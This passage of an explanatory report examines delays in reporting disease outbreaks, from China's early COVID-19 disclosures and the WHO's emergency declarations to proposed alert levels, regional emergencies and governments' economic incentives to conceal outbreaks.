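According to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, national health officials used a closed conference call on 14 January to warn of a major public health event. The public learned of the danger on 20 January, when Chinese experts confirmed on television that people were infecting each other and President Xi issued a warning. The Associated Press (2020) reported that more than 3,000 people were infected between the call and the public warning. That figure relies on internal documents and on estimates that experts made afterwards, so officials could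 not have known it at the time. But the conference call suggests they already thought the danger was serious, so scientific uncertainty does not easily explain this part of the delay.

### The delay from China to the WHO

Whether China answered the WHO on time depends on when the WHO made its verification request. The Panel says the WHO's regional office asked for further information on 1 January and made the formal request under Article 10 on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO that day, so by this account they met the 24-hour deadline. But the Congressional Research Service quotes Ryan saying that the WHO's China office formally requested verification on 1 January. In that case, the briefing came about a day late.

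China also had a duty to notify the WHO without being asked. The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may not have done so. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, told BBC News (2021) that the failure to report was a clear violation of the IHR.

China's defenders could reply that the time limits for assessment and notification add up to 72 hours. If this period began when Gao heard the news, it ended late on 2 January, so a report on 3 January was only slightly late. This count is generous, because a cluster of unexplained pneumonia that resembles SARS gives two yes answers in Annex 2 almost at once, and local officials should have told Beijing earlier. However, the WHO already knew about the outbreak by 31 December, so a punctual notification would have helped the WHO little unless it contained more than the city's bulletin.

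The WHO needed the follow-up information more. The IHR require that information to be "sufficiently detailed" but do not specify how much detail is sufficient. In the Panel's press release, Singh said the chronology showed where the duties "are not precise enough".

The genome is the clearest example. The Wuhan Institute of Virology decoded it by 2 January, and two other government laboratories did so by 5 January. The National Health Commission had issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen, and to get consistent results by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. Those are reasons to control samples and check findings, but they don't justify withholding a genetic sequence, since publishing one does not let a virus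 escape.

Zhang submitted his sequence to an American database on 5 January, but other scientists could not see it until he published it on an open website on 11 January. The government laboratories released theirs the next day, according to the Associated Press. The AP says China held back the genome for more than a week after three government laboratories had decoded it, but by the AP's own dates the delay was ten days for the first laboratory and seven days for the other two.

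A few days mattered because other countries needed the sequence to identify their own cases. Airport officials in Thailand stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever. Local scientists worked out that she had a new coronavirus, but they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand confirmed her case on 13 January, two days after Zhang published. The WHO released its first instructions for a test on the same day, which suggests the missing sequence had been holding up this work.

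The Panel records that Chinese officials gave the WHO a more complete list of cases on 16 January. The Associated Press reports that the WHO waited at least two weeks after the genome's release for detailed patient data.

### The leaked recordings

The Associated Press based much of its account on recordings of internal WHO meetings. Another version of its report, *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020), quotes WHO staff at greater length. In the week of 6 January, the epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove told colleagues that they had "very minimal information", not enough to plan properly. Gauden Galea, the WHO's top official in China, said at another meeting that China was giving the WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

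Galea's complaint shows how little the confidential channel was worth by then, since the WHO cannot assess anything in a quarter of an hour.

In the second week of January, Ryan said it was time to "shift gears" and put more pressure on China. He feared a repeat of SARS, when the WHO had also struggled to get updates. He also had an argument that might appeal to Beijing. If the WHO could analyse the data independently, other countries would have a reason to trust its conclusions. Otherwise they would doubt what China said about the spread of the virus and act on their own.

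The WHO praised China in public. In its notice of 12 January, *COVID-19* (2020), it said it was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations" and of China's commitment to share information regularly. The notice reported no infections among health workers and no clear evidence of transmission between people. It gave health ministries abroad no indication that the WHO's own experts considered the data inadequate.

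The staff were cautious because they worried about losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a professor of global health at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that if the WHO had pushed too hard, China might have expelled it. But he thought Tedros's continued defence of China had damaged the organisation's credibility. Ali Mokdad, of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, believed faster action by both China and the WHO would have saved lives, though he accepted that a confrontation might have cut off information altogether.

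The WHO later got more access. A small team visited Wuhan on 20–21 January, and on 28 January Tedros agreed with Chinese leaders in Beijing that an international group of scientists would come. Nobody can tell whether the WHO secured these visits by praising China, or whether it could have secured them sooner by applying pressure.

The WHO could also have taken a middle course by thanking China for what it had shared and listing what it still needed, such as the dates when patients fell ill and the results of tests on their contacts. Governments could then have judged how much to rely on the WHO's assessment. An international body that depended on an AI developer for data would face a similar choice whenever it publicly described that developer's cooperation.

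The recordings are limited as evidence. The Associated Press chose which parts to quote and could not give the WHO the audio or transcripts without endangering its sources, so the officials it named declined to answer questions. The WHO said in a statement that its staff had shared information equally with all member states and had spoken frankly with governments at all levels.

China rejects the criticism. Liu Mingzhu, of the National Health Commission, said in May 2020 that it had shared information in an "open, transparent and responsible manner" since the outbreak began. The Panel said in its January 2021 interim report that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully in January 2020. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* describes Beijing's reception of that report as rocky.

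### The delay from the WHO to the world

The WHO took five days to send all governments a notice. It spent the first three seeking verification from China and issued the notice two days after China's briefing. The Independent Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, says that Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January, before the WHO sent its notice, that they would screen incoming travellers.

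Five years later, WHO defended its record in a statement, pointing out that it activated its emergency systems on 1 January 2020 and informed the world on 4 January. That is a fair defence of the first alert. The more serious criticism concerns what WHO said over the next two weeks about whether people could infect each other.

On 14 January, the same day as the closed conference call in China, the WHO was still saying that there was no clear evidence that the virus was spreading between people. Its regional office first mentioned evidence of limited human-to-human transmission on 19 January. The Panel acknowledges that, in the meantime, the WHO warned that such transmission was possible and recommended precautions for health workers. But the Panel thinks the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people unless the evidence specifically showed otherwise.

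The Panel's approach would change what a lack of evidence means. "No clear evidence" could mean that investigators had tested patients' contacts and found no infections, or that they had hardly looked. The WHO lacked the data to tell which was true, yet a reader could easily take the phrase as reassurance. But the Panel's approach would cause more false alarms. Some new respiratory viruses spread poorly between people, and a country that reported one might face travel bans for little reason. The Panel accepted that risk because a fast-spreading virus leaves little time to correct a mistake.

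By the time the Emergency Committee met on 22 January, China had confirmed transmission between people. The committee met for more than seven hours over two days and heard from officials from China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea (WHO, 2020). WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports "divergent views" on whether the event was a PHEIC. The committee advised that it was not, but agreed that the situation was urgent and asked to meet again within days.

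Tedros accepted the advice. According to Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020), he said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. PreventionWeb's explanation of the decision, *Coronavirus outbreak*, notes that scientists knew the virus had spread to health workers and other close contacts but did not yet know how infectious it was.

The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It says this just after listing the four questions in Annex 2, which is confusing because those questions are for deciding whether to notify the WHO, not whether to declare an emergency. But its conclusion also fits the definition of a PHEIC. The virus was new, travellers had already carried it to other countries, and it might well need a coordinated response. It was unclear how infectious the virus was, and therefore how bad the outbreak might become,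 but the definition has no threshold for severity.

The Panel admitted that it had the benefit of hindsight. The committee could only advise for or against a PHEIC, which later led to proposals for an intermediate alert. But Tedros could have declared a PHEIC despite the committee's split, as he did for mpox in 2022.

He went to Beijing instead and reconvened the committee on 30 January. WHO stressed in April 2020 that this was only two days after the first reports of limited human-to-human transmission outside China. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and he declared one that day. The committee's statement (WHO, 2020) counted 83 cases in 18 countries outside China, only seven of them in people who had not travelled to China. The Panel gives 98 cases in 18 countries, perhaps from a later count.

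### The delay from the declaration to national action

The committee thought countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Most governments did not act on this advice, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". On 4 February, Tedros reported 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By 11 March there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries, including China.

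It gave two reasons: governments did not understand how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than taking strong measures against a danger that was still uncertain. The way countries tested people made waiting look safer than it was. At first, many tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they missed infections that had spread locally. A government could then point to its low number of local cases as a reason not to test more widely.

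Some governments did act. The United States declared its own public health emergency the day after the WHO's declaration and barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, although the WHO had not recommended travel restrictions. The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively did much better. Several in Asia adapted plans they had made after SARS or MERS. The comparison suggests that governments' responses depended more on their preparation and experience than on the WHO's alarm, which they all received at the same time, but it cannot prove this because the Panel chose the countries partly for their good or bad results.

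The WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March seemed to have a greater effect, although the word had no legal meaning under the IHR at the time. The WHO had hesitated to use it, partly because officials feared that governments would think the virus was unstoppable and give up. In *Coronavirus*, written for Chatham House, Clift (2020) counted at least 16 countries that announced lockdowns of varying strictness in the week after the announcement. He thought the announcement must have had some influence, but conceded that governments could by then see the disease spreading around them. Italy had locked down two days before the announcement. Clift added that very few members of the public know what a PHEIC is, which may help to explain why the January declaration put so little pressure on governments.

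### What an earlier response might have achieved

Retrospective Chinese data cited by the Associated Press suggest that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, which means that infections doubled about every four days. At that rate, an outbreak more than doubles in five days and grows three- to fourfold in a week. These are rough averages, because the true rate probably changed during the month, especially after Wuhan locked down on 23 January.

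Models also suggest that China's measures, and their timing, reduced the number of cases. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites a study by Yang and colleagues, who estimated that the epidemic would have been three times as large if China had introduced its measures five days later. It also cites Lai and colleagues (2020), who estimated that without measures such as travel restrictions, isolation and social distancing, there would have been 67 times as many cases by 29 February.

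Chinese officials confirmed transmission between people on 20 January, after six days of public silence, and Wuhan locked down three days later. At the same growth rate, if they had confirmed it on 14 January and the lockdown had followed just as quickly, the outbreak would have been about a third of the size when the lockdown began. This assumes that the government would have been equally willing to close the city when there were fewer reported cases, which is far from certain.

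These figures do not show what an earlier PHEIC would have achieved. Lai and Yang and their colleagues estimated the effects of measures that keep infected people away from others, and a declaration does not impose such measures. China locked down Wuhan a week before the WHO declared the emergency, while many other countries waited until about six weeks after the declaration to lock down. If Tedros had declared a PHEIC on 22 January, governments would have had eight more days of warning, but the benefit would have depended on whether they acted sooner as a result.

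The Panel's findings about February suggest that an earlier declaration might not have changed the outcome. Governments that did little after the declaration on 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 other countries, would probably have done no more a week earlier, when there were fewer cases. The few that were ready to respond might have gained useful time. An earlier warning that the virus was spreading between people might have helped more than an earlier declaration, because hospitals could have begun protecting their staff without waiting for governments to act.

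## One alarm level or several

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR) as they stood in 2020, an outbreak either was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or it wasn't. Critics of this yes-or-no system say that it encourages the WHO to wait until it is sure, and that governments get no formal warning in the meantime. Tedros agreed when he declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, saying that the system had a red light and a green light but also needed a yellow one. According to Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say*, he wanted health systems to begin preparing before a full international crisis.

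An article on the legal debate site Verfassungsblog says the WHO declares a PHEIC only once an event is already acute and has begun to spread internationally. The legal definition is broader, since a risk of spread is enough, but the article's description fits several past declarations. The affected country can lose flights and trade after a declaration, so experts have a reason to hold off when the evidence is doubtful.

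By 22 January 2020, when the Emergency Committee split, the WHO had already sent governments a notice and technical guidance, so the complaint about missing signals is only partly right. Neither came with an official alarm level that ministers could use to judge how worried to be.

### The case for a yellow light

The 2020 World Health Assembly asked for a study of additional ways to alert the world to the severity or scale of an emergency. A Review Committee was already examining how the IHR had worked during COVID-19, and it considered an intermediate alert between the WHO's ordinary notices and a PHEIC. Its chair set out the arguments in slides for member states titled *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR* (Wieler, 2021).

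An intermediate alert would let governments prepare in stages, in proportion to the risk, and let donors match their funding to the seriousness of the event. It could also apply to a single region. Countries might report outbreaks sooner if they expected an intermediate alert rather than a PHEIC and the travel restrictions that tend to follow.

This last benefit depends on foreign governments reacting more mildly to a yellow light, and they might not. *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (Ravelo, 2024) describes how several high-income countries banned travellers from southern Africa when South Africa reported the Omicron variant. They did this without any new declaration from the WHO. A yellow light could give nervous governments an official reason to do the same.

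An intermediate alert might also bring little money. Wieler warns in his slides that such an alert is not useful if it only alerts people, and that it would need defined measures and resources. Without them, a country could suffer the losses of a PHEIC and get none of the help. Even a full PHEIC does not guarantee much funding. Two days after the Ebola declaration of May 2026, the WHO's own emergency funding for the outbreak was $3.9 million, according to The Whistler, a Nigerian news site. In June, WHO (2026) announced a joint plan with Africa's public health agency that aimed to raise $518 million for six months' work.

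There were practical objections too. Nobody had settled whether the Director-General or a committee would choose the level, or on what criteria. It was unclear what the WHO would do at a yellow level that it did not already do through Disease Outbreak News. And a yellow light could mislead if an outbreak was still mild or confined to one region but already needed worldwide attention.

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) shows how an intermediate alert level could help or harm. In June 2019 the committee thought the risk of regional spread was very high but advised against a PHEIC. With an intermediate level, it could have formally warned of that risk. But in July, when it actually supported a PHEIC, it might have kept the intermediate alert instead. Nobody knows whether intermediate alerts would more often add warnings or replace full declarations, because the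 WHO has never had such a level under the IHR.

Wenham, Kavanagh and six colleagues (2021) made a more basic objection in *Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern*, published in *The Lancet*. They concluded that the trouble with PHEICs is governments' refusal to act together on expert advice, not a shortage of levels. February 2020 is good evidence for this, because most governments had received the WHO's highest formal alarm and still waited. A government that ignores the highest alarm is unlikely to do anything expensive at a lower one. It might still take cheap steps, such as checking its stock of laboratory tests, and an early warning is mostly meant to prompt steps like these.

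### The World Alert and Response Notice

In May 2021 the Review Committee decided against an intermediate alarm level. Ravelo (2021), in *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*, reports that the committee wanted the WHO to publish its rapid risk assessments more assertively. These could appear in Disease Outbreak News or in a new "World Alert and Response Notice" (WARN), which would also tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis.

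A WARN would not put the outbreak in a legal category, so nobody would have to agree on whether it had crossed a threshold. The WHO could publish what it knew, say how uncertain it was and revise the notice the following week. Its confidential risk assessments already contained graded judgements, and the committee wanted more people to see them.

But a WARN would differ little from Disease Outbreak News, and a busy ministry might treat it as one more notice. Article 11 would also still limit what the WHO could publish. To address part of this problem, the committee recommended that the WHO share unverified information about a significant risk if the information was already public and the government had not answered a verification request. That would have helped with a leak like the one in Wuhan, but not with an outbreak that nobody had mentioned in public.

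People's Health Movement (2021), an activist network, welcomed the rejection of intermediate alerts but called the WARN system "highly invasive of national sovereignty". It wanted the WHO to focus on response capacity and better funding for public health systems. The sovereignty objection has some merit, because a frightening notice could do as much economic damage as a declaration. The WHO could also issue a WARN without the consultation that Article 12 requires before a PHEIC, so the affected government would have fewer chances to object.

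The committee also suggested replacing the acronym PHEIC and offered PHEMIC as one alternative. People pronounce PHEIC much like "fake", which was awkward when false stories about the virus were widespread.

The idea of a lower level came back in the negotiations to amend the IHR. In April 2024 the bureau, the group of member states coordinating the talks, proposed an "early action alert" for events that were not PHEICs. The same draft also contained a new level above the PHEIC, and the Assembly adopted only that higher level.

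### The pandemic emergency

The new level is called a pandemic emergency. Under the text published by the European Commission, an event qualifies only if it is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, so a chemical leak could be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency. The event must also meet all four conditions below, which negotiators changed between April and June 2024.

| Condition | April 2024 draft | Adopted text |
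|---|---|---|
| Spread | The disease is spreading, or is likely to spread, to and within several countries across WHO regions. | It has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will. |
| Health systems | It exceeds, or is likely to exceed, those countries' capacity to respond. | It exceeds their capacity, or there is a high risk that it will. |
| Disruption | It causes, or is likely to cause, social, economic or political disruption. | It causes substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade, or there is a high risk that it will. |
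| Action needed | It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international coordination, involving all of government and society. | No change |

The condition on spread excludes an outbreak that stays in one country, however deadly it is. The condition on health systems depends on hospital capacity as well as the disease, so a virus that rich countries could manage might still qualify by overwhelming poorer ones. The text doesn't specify how many countries' health systems must be overwhelmed.

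Disruption depends partly on how people and governments react. If frightened governments close their borders, the lost trade counts towards the condition. The last condition has no "high risk" alternative, so the need for broad international action must already exist.

Whenever the Director-General declares a PHEIC, Article 12 now requires him to decide, after considering the same information, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Tedros first had to do this for Ebola in May 2026. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says that the outbreak was a PHEIC but did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. He reached the same conclusion in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

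### Whether the higher level comes too late

Lawrence Gostin, the health law expert, served on the committee that reviewed the proposed amendments. He told Ravelo in April 2024 that the aim should be to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, and that by the time of a pandemic emergency it is "really almost too late to do anything about it". He preferred a series of alerts that would begin much earlier:

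1. a potential PHEIC
2. an intermediate emergency
3. a PHEIC
4. a PHEIC with pandemic potential

Gostin thought that gradual alerts would also protect the WHO from accusations of raising false alarms, which it faced over swine flu in 2009. He worried that the public would not be able to tell a "pandemic" from a "pandemic emergency", both of which the draft defined. He still supported the draft but asked for clearer wording.

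The words "high risk" partly answer his objection, since they let the Director-General act before hospitals are full. PAHO's *World Health Assembly agreement reached* (2024) gives the purpose as triggering more effective cooperation on events that have become pandemics or are at risk of doing so. The IHR did not define a pandemic when COVID-19 emerged, as Think Global Health points out. The WHO's use of the word in March 2020 seemed to move governments more than the PHEIC had, but there was no rule for when the WHO should use it. There is now a legal test for a closely related term, which one official, the Director-General, has to apply.

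The events of early 2020 suggest that a pandemic emergency would most plausibly have been declared sometime in February. The committee could not agree on a PHEIC on 22 January, so it would hardly have agreed that day that the outbreak met a stricter test. A pandemic emergency was also unlikely on 30 January, when the committee still thought that countries could stop the virus. A February declaration would have come too late to contain the virus in Wuhan, as Gostin feared, but still weeks before most countries locked down, and they could have used the time to prepare their hospitals.

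The higher level adds little to what the WHO must do under the IHR. Under the 2024 amendments, any PHEIC already requires the WHO to assess countries' need for vaccines, tests and other health products, publish the results and work to remove barriers to access. Gostin asked whether the separate pandemic agreement, and its planned system for sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, would apply only after the WHO declares a pandemic emergency. If so, a late declaration would delay supplies as well as the warning.

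Adding a level at the top may also weaken the one below it. In May 2026 Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* called the PHEIC the WHO's "second-highest level of alert". The decision not to declare a pandemic emergency was reasonable, because the committee had rated the risk as high in the affected countries and the region but low globally. Still, a minister in Nairobi could have taken that decision as reassurance, and by November travellers had carried the disease to Kenya.

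### Regional emergencies

Regional bodies can also alert governments. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC had gained the power to declare continental emergencies in 2022, the same year the European Union introduced its own emergency declarations.

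Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* introduces an essay on Africa CDC's power to declare emergencies by Roojin Habibi, a global health lawyer who served with Gostin on the committee reviewing the amendments. She sees the power as a legitimate response to a system that has often acted late when Africans were dying, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and thinks Africa CDC may have forced the WHO to act on mpox. The dates are consistent with that but don't prove it. Even the first emergency committee, which met quickly in 2009, took up to 48 hours to convene, so the WHO had probably started preparing its mpox meeting before Africa CDC declared an emergency.

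Habibi's main concern is who may declare what, on what basis and with what consequences. Africa CDC's statute mentions continental emergencies but does not define them or give criteria. For mpox, a 20-member advisory group wrote its own definition and developed criteria in nine areas, including disease severity, effects on health systems and public fear. Another group could change both in the next outbreak, so she wants governments to negotiate the rules and put them into law.

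The 2026 Ebola outbreak partly supports her concern. Africa CDC's *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* (2026) says in one place that the agency declared the outbreak on 15 May, and in another that it declared the continental emergency on 18 May. The earlier date seems to refer to an alert. Africa CDC's *Ebola Response* (2026) says the agency warned the continent of regional spread on 15 May, the day the DRC and Uganda announced their outbreaks. Its head then consulted Tedros and asked the advisory group to meet. This time the WHO declared an emergency first, on 17 May.

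A second body helps most against delay when the WHO is slow because it pays too little attention to a region. For example, people in Africa had been dying of mpox for decades before the WHO declared a PHEIC over the disease in 2022. A second body helps less when the affected government causes the delay. Africa CDC must consult the affected states closely before it declares an emergency, and it serves the union they belong to and depends largely on them for case numbers. Its declaration also does not permit the WHO to release a confidential notification, because a regional emergency is not one of the release conditions in Article 11. Similarly, a second AI body would be a check on the first only if it had its own access to the evidence.

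Two alarms can also confuse people. Africa CDC and the WHO could disagree about whether an emergency exists or when it has ended, and donors would have to decide which to believe. Habibi thinks the mpox declarations briefly exposed a rivalry between them. She also notes that neither has the money or staff to supply vaccines and health workers quickly alone, so a second declaration may increase the competition for attention without bringing much more help.

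So far the WHO and Africa CDC have limited the confusion by working together after declaring separately. Africa CDC (2026) describes a joint Ebola response with a single team, plan, budget and monitoring framework, a model they had already used for mpox and cholera. Their separate reviews of the outbreak have also reached similar conclusions so far. The WHO extended the PHEIC in August. In September, allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* (2026) reported that Africa CDC's advisers were cautiously optimistic but still considered the outbreak a continental emergency.

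## Why governments hold back reports

A government that reports an outbreak can get foreign doctors, vaccines and laboratory help, and has a better chance of stopping the disease early. But other countries may respond by closing their borders and refusing its goods. The reporting country bears much of the resulting economic loss, while its neighbours share the benefit of the warning. A finance minister may therefore have good reasons to oppose a notification the health minister wants to send.

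### What Peru and India lost

Peruvian health workers identified cholera on the coast north of Lima in late January 1991. Within two weeks the European Community had stopped buying Peruvian fish, according to Cash and Narasimhan in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. The Community later banned all imports from Peru, and Argentina suspended an international football match. In April, the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control reported that there was no documented case of imported food causing a cholera outbreak in another country.

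Estimates of the damage differ widely. Cash and Narasimhan cite more than $770 million in lost trade in 1991 and $150 million in lost tourism. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, put lost food sales and tourism together at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in illness and lost work. By contrast, Suárez and Bradford (1993), in *The Economic Impact of the Cholera Epidemic in Peru*, a study for the US aid agency, estimated losses of only $50.4 million in tourism, exports, fisheries and related business, and about $150 million from treatment, missed work and early deaths.

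Suárez and Bradford worked from second-hand data and called their own figures rough. But they found little information on how anyone had calculated the larger early estimates, so their estimate of $50.4 million deserves at least as much weight. The early estimates may still have influenced other governments more. In March 1991, Lima's chamber of commerce and Peru's cabinet office each gave a figure of $1 billion, nearly a third of the country's annual exports, and a foreign minister deciding whether to report cholera that spring would have heard that number.

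India lost more from a much smaller outbreak. On 20 September 1994, a hospital in Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonic plague. Officials declared an outbreak immediately instead of waiting a week for laboratory confirmation. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. The WHO had asked governments not to restrict travel or trade, but several countries stopped flights, Bangladesh closed its border crossings to people and goods, and Italy embargoed all Indian cargo. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season, and most estimates put its total losses at over $2 billion.

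Officials reported 876 cases, based on symptoms, and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, but an Indian institute later reported that no case met the WHO's laboratory standard for plague. The United States had 14 confirmed cases that year. Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed cases than India in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted their travel or trade in response. Cash and Narasimhan blame the difference partly on television pictures of people fleeing in masks.

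Neither government could have hidden its outbreak for long. Peru had 1,859 people in hospital with suspected cholera by 9 February, and panic in a city is hard to conceal. Both countries would probably have suffered similar losses if a journalist had broken the news. The two cases therefore show the losses a country can suffer when others learn of an outbreak, but they don't show how many governments keep quiet to avoid them.

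### The bans after Omicron

South Africa is a better example of a country that suffered for being open. Its scientists found the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus through routine genetic sequencing, and the government reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day, the United Kingdom announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too, and by 28 November the WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant.

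Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe before the first travel bans. The United States kept its ban on eight southern African countries until 31 December, when Omicron was spreading widely among Americans.

The bans came at the start of the southern summer, the main season for foreign visitors. Their cost is hard to estimate because the pandemic had already reduced tourism. A country with weaker laboratories would have found the variant later and might have avoided being the first to face bans. Governments that saw this had a reason to search less thoroughly for new variants, as well as a reason not to report what they found.

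### Article 43 and how often governments ignore it

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, a 2026 article, describes a bargain dating back to the cholera conference of 1851, in which governments report disease and other governments, in return, limit health measures that harm trade. Doubts about whether either side was keeping to it helped start the revision of the IHR in 1995. The briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* attributes the revision to uneven compliance during outbreaks in Peru and India and an Ebola outbreak in Zaire.

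Article 43 of the IHR now limits what other countries may do. A government may go further than the WHO recommends, but it must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection. It must base its measures on scientific principles and evidence of a risk. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on the available information, including the WHO's advice.

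A government must also inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons if a measure significantly interferes with traffic. Significant interference generally means turning away people or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The WHO may ask the government to reconsider, and the government must review the measure within three months. An affected country can request consultations, but neither it nor the WHO can force the government to lift a ban.

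About a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel restrictions in response to swine flu in 2009 and to Ebola in 2014, although the WHO thought these measures added little protection. COVID-19 led to far more restrictions. In February 2020, Roojin Habibi, Gian Luca Burci and other global health lawyers argued in *The Lancet* that many restrictions on travellers from China violated Article 43. They noted that at least two-thirds of those countries had not reported their measures to the WHO. By late April, every destination in the world had some travel restriction, according to the UN's tourism agency.

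These figures do not show how many governments broke the rule. A ban can be lawful if no milder measure would give the protection a government wants, and in early 2020 a government could reasonably say that nobody knew enough about the virus to be sure whether one would. Proving that a government failed to report its measures is easier because it does not require judging the science.

Even if every government complied with Article 43, some of the losses would remain, because the article binds governments and not airlines or tourists. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* found that government decisions only partly explained why travel stopped during the West African Ebola epidemic. The 2024 amendments did little to strengthen the rules on travel restrictions.

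### Money and aid after a declaration

Help from abroad can offset some of these losses. On 24 July 2019, a week after the WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. The timing suggests the declaration helped secure the money, though the disease had just reached the city of Goma, which might have persuaded donors anyway.

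Other money arrives late or not at all. The insurance arm of the World Bank's pandemic fund never paid out for the same outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Such terms do little to reward early reporting, because a government that reports early and contains the disease will not qualify. After the WHO declared a PHEIC over Zika in February 2016, President Obama asked Congress for about $1.8 billion. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September.

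Aid of this kind pays for fighting the disease and does not replace lost exports. Cash and Narasimhan proposed a separate fund, run by the World Trade Organization on the WHO's advice, to help countries that suffer economic losses. The 2024 amendments created a body to coordinate and seek funding for health systems, but included no compensation for lost trade. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak can therefore be fairly sure of losing trade but much less sure of getting help.

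### A simple model of the decision

A few symbols make the trade-off clearer. Suppose a government has found an outbreak that nobody else knows about:

- **A** is the value of outside help and earlier control if it reports.
- **L** is what it loses in trade and travel after an honest report.
- **p** is the probability that others discover the outbreak if it conceals it.
- **D** is what it loses in trade and travel if they do.
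- **R** is any extra penalty for having concealed it, including damage to its reputation.

Reporting brings A − L. Concealment costs nothing if it works and D + R if it fails, so on average it brings −p(D + R). The government does better by reporting when

A − L > −p(D + R), or equivalently p > (L − A) / (D + R).

The numbers below are invented. In the starting case, A is 20, L and D are both 100, and R is 30. Reporting then yields −80 and concealment yields −130p, so a government does better by reporting only if p, the chance of discovery, is above 80/130, or about 0.62.

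| Change to the starting case | Reporting pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.62 |
| Honest reporters lose 50 instead of 100 | 0.23 |
| Honest reporters and exposed concealers both lose 50 | 0.38 |
| Help rises from 20 to 50 | 0.38 |
| The penalty rises from 30 to 60 | 0.50 |
| There is no penalty | 0.80 |

The threshold would fall much further if other countries eased restrictions only for governments that had reported promptly. Halving restrictions on everyone would lower it to 0.38, while halving them only for prompt reporters would lower it to 0.23. But Article 43 protects a country caught hiding an outbreak as much as one that reported on the first day.

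An extra 30 in help also encourages reporting more than an extra 30 in penalties, because the government is certain to receive the help but faces the penalty only if it is caught. According to One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, failing to report carries no penalties, so in practice R may be little more than damage to a government's reputation.

The chance of discovery depends on the country as well as the disease. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links wider internet access and a freer press to shorter delays in reporting outbreaks. Journalists and doctors who can publish make concealment riskier, though countries with a free press may also have better clinics, which could also shorten delays. Discovery could be much less likely when evidence never leaves an organisation's own computers, as with some evidence of AI acceleration.

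The model includes only a single choice between reporting and hiding. A real government can also wait a week to see whether the outbreak dies out. Waiting may let the disease spread, so the eventual loss D may be larger than L. If D were 200 in the starting case, the threshold would fall to about 0.35. But a minister who expects to leave office before anyone discovers the outbreak may give that loss little weight.

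### What published models add

Malani and Laxminarayan's model has three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and the WHO. The country first decides how much to spend looking for disease. If a test is positive, the country decides whether to report it. The WHO then chooses how much medical help to give, and the trading partners choose how severely to restrict trade.

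In the basic version, the country reports if its losses from the restrictions would be smaller than the harm that the WHO's help would prevent. This is the simple model with no chance of discovery, where the country reports only if A is greater than L. The important difference is that trading partners choose the restrictions, whereas the simple model treats them as fixed. Trading partners act to protect themselves and ignore the reporting country's losses, so the restrictions are harsher than they would be if everyone's losses counted.

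The next version lets trading partners restrict trade without a report if they suspect an outbreak that the country has missed or hidden. This makes reporting more attractive, because staying silent can also lead to restrictions. In 2005, for example, Vietnam tried to keep out bird flu by banning poultry from 16 countries, including some that had not reported it. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, a later paper by the same researchers, also concludes that not all sanctions discourage reporting.

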